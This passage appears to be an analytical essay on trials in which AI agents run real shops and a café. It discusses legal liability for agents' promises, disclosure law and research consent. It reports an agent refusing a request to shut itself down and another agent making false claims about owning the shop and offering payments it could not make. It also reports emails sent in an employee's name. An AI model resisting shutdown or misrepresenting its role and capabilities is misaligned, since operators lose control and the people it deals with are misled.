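Andon Labs doubts that its promises to staff can last. Blooloop quotes its statement that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, followed by "For now." The firm expects that people won't be able to stay in the loop and that such guarantees "will be intractable". This is convincing for the review of every dismissal, which takes a person's time, but much less so for guaranteed pay, which a company can write into a contract and fund in advance. If Andon Labs stopped guaranteeing wages as models improved, that would be its choice.

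Lichtenberg reports that the agent Vendo refused when a Fortune employee asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. That may have been sensible, since otherwise any visitor could close the shop. But the operator needs a way to switch the agent off that doesn't depend on its agreement.

Requiring human approval makes a trial safer but gives the agent less autonomy. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it asks Andon Labs to approve large expenses, changes to opening hours and new policies. It also said that a member of staff had told it to stop deferring every decision. Luna's statements about itself aren't always reliable, but the criticism makes sense, because a trial in which the agent asks about everything mostly tests the person who answers.

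Andon Labs could ease this conflict by having a person check messages that could harm or inconvenience outsiders, as Willison recommends. Luna could still waste the company's own money on candles, because Andon Labs agreed to that risk. Checking every email would slow the agent down a lot, so the firm might review only first contacts, cancellations and anything addressed to an official. The trial would lose some information about how an unsupervised agent treats strangers, but the firm could recover part of it by saving each draft before the reviewer changes it.

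### Who answers for an agent's promises?

Luna told Sherwood News that if the shop's employees formed a union, they would be "bargaining with me", as the shop's owner and operator. This is wrong because Andon Labs employs them. In the same interview, Luna said that Andon Labs fully owns the shop. An agent has no legal personality, so it can't own a business, owe wages or pay damages.

The best-known ruling on an AI's promises is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. According to another page on the site, they couldn't apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

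Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

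The ruling doesn't bind courts in California or Sweden, but its reasoning applies well to shop agents. Entrepreneur describes an employee who had forgotten her credit card and asked Luna for an advance on her pay. Luna offered to send the money by Venmo, though it had no Venmo account. If she had reasonably relied on that offer and lost money, she could have made a similar claim against Andon Labs.

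The customer who bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 would have a weaker case. He had steered the agent towards the deal, and courts are often reluctant to enforce a bargain that one side must have known was a mistake. A company therefore doesn't have to honour every absurd promise its agent makes, but it can't avoid responsibility for plausible ones by blaming the software.

A California law known as AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

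The rules on disclosure have gaps. California's 2019 bot law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Luna's telephone job interviews probably fall outside it. The EU's AI Act goes further and, since 2 August 2026, has required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it's obvious. That should cover Mona's emails to suppliers from that date.

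A café managed by an AI probably doesn't need a sign saying so for customers who only speak to a barista. Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) says most of the café's visitors don't know that its manager is an AI. This matters less than hiding it from a job applicant, because a customer can judge the coffee without knowing who manages the café.

EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to face a purely automated decision with serious effects, and its examples include automated hiring. Most exceptions require the employer to offer human review. If nobody at Andon Labs checked Mona's rejections, unsuccessful applicants may have had grounds to complain, even though the advertisement was honest. The AI Act's stricter duties for hiring and management systems haven't taken effect yet.

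In California, rules in force since October 2025 confirm that discrimination law covers automated employment decisions, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They don't create a general duty to tell applicants that the interviewer is an AI. That same month, the governor vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to dismiss someone. Luna's dismissal of an employee might well have complied with that bill, because people reviewed the decision.

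### Should the trials have needed consent?

Researchers who experiment on people usually face stricter conditions. For federally funded research in the United States, an ethics board normally has to approve the plan. Participants must learn the purpose and risks before they agree to take part, and they must be free to leave without penalty. Private companies that pay for their own trials generally fall outside these rules.

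The office shops came closest to this standard, although Anthropic's account of Project Vend doesn't mention an ethics board. Employees knew they were dealing with an AI and could buy their drinks elsewhere. The boutique's staff also knew, but they can't leave the experiment without quitting their jobs. Suppliers who didn't know about the experiment couldn't agree to it.

An ethics board can waive consent under certain conditions, chiefly that the risk is minimal, the research isn't practicable without the waiver, and people's rights don't suffer. The case of a supplier who receives one odd order might meet these conditions, especially if someone explains the experiment afterwards. The case of the San Francisco applicants probably wouldn't, because Mona's advertisement showed that an agent can recruit openly. A board would also be unlikely to approve emails sent in an employee's name without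 that employee's permission.

Defenders of the trials can reply that ordinary businesses experiment on people all the time without asking an ethics board. A supermarket tries a higher price for milk, or a restaurant owner puts an inexperienced relative in charge, and that relative may also send suppliers panicked emails at the weekend. If Andon Labs can run a café badly without permission, it would be odd to require permission because it also records the results.

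This is a good reply for most of what happened in the shops. Buying a candle over an awkward telephone shouldn't require a consent form. But an ordinary owner loses money when customers and suppliers give up on the business, and so has a strong reason to fix whatever drove them away. Andon Labs has less reason to do so, because failures are part of what it wants to study.

The comparison does not excuse deception either. A restaurant owner may hire the nephew, but may not let him sign a licence application as the head waiter. Andon Labs could avoid much of the problem by adding two lines to the bottom of each agent's emails, saying that an AI wrote the message and giving the number of a person who can correct it. Some suppliers might then bargain harder or refuse to reply. The EU now requires disclosure in most such exchanges, so a realistic trial there also needs to measure those reactions.
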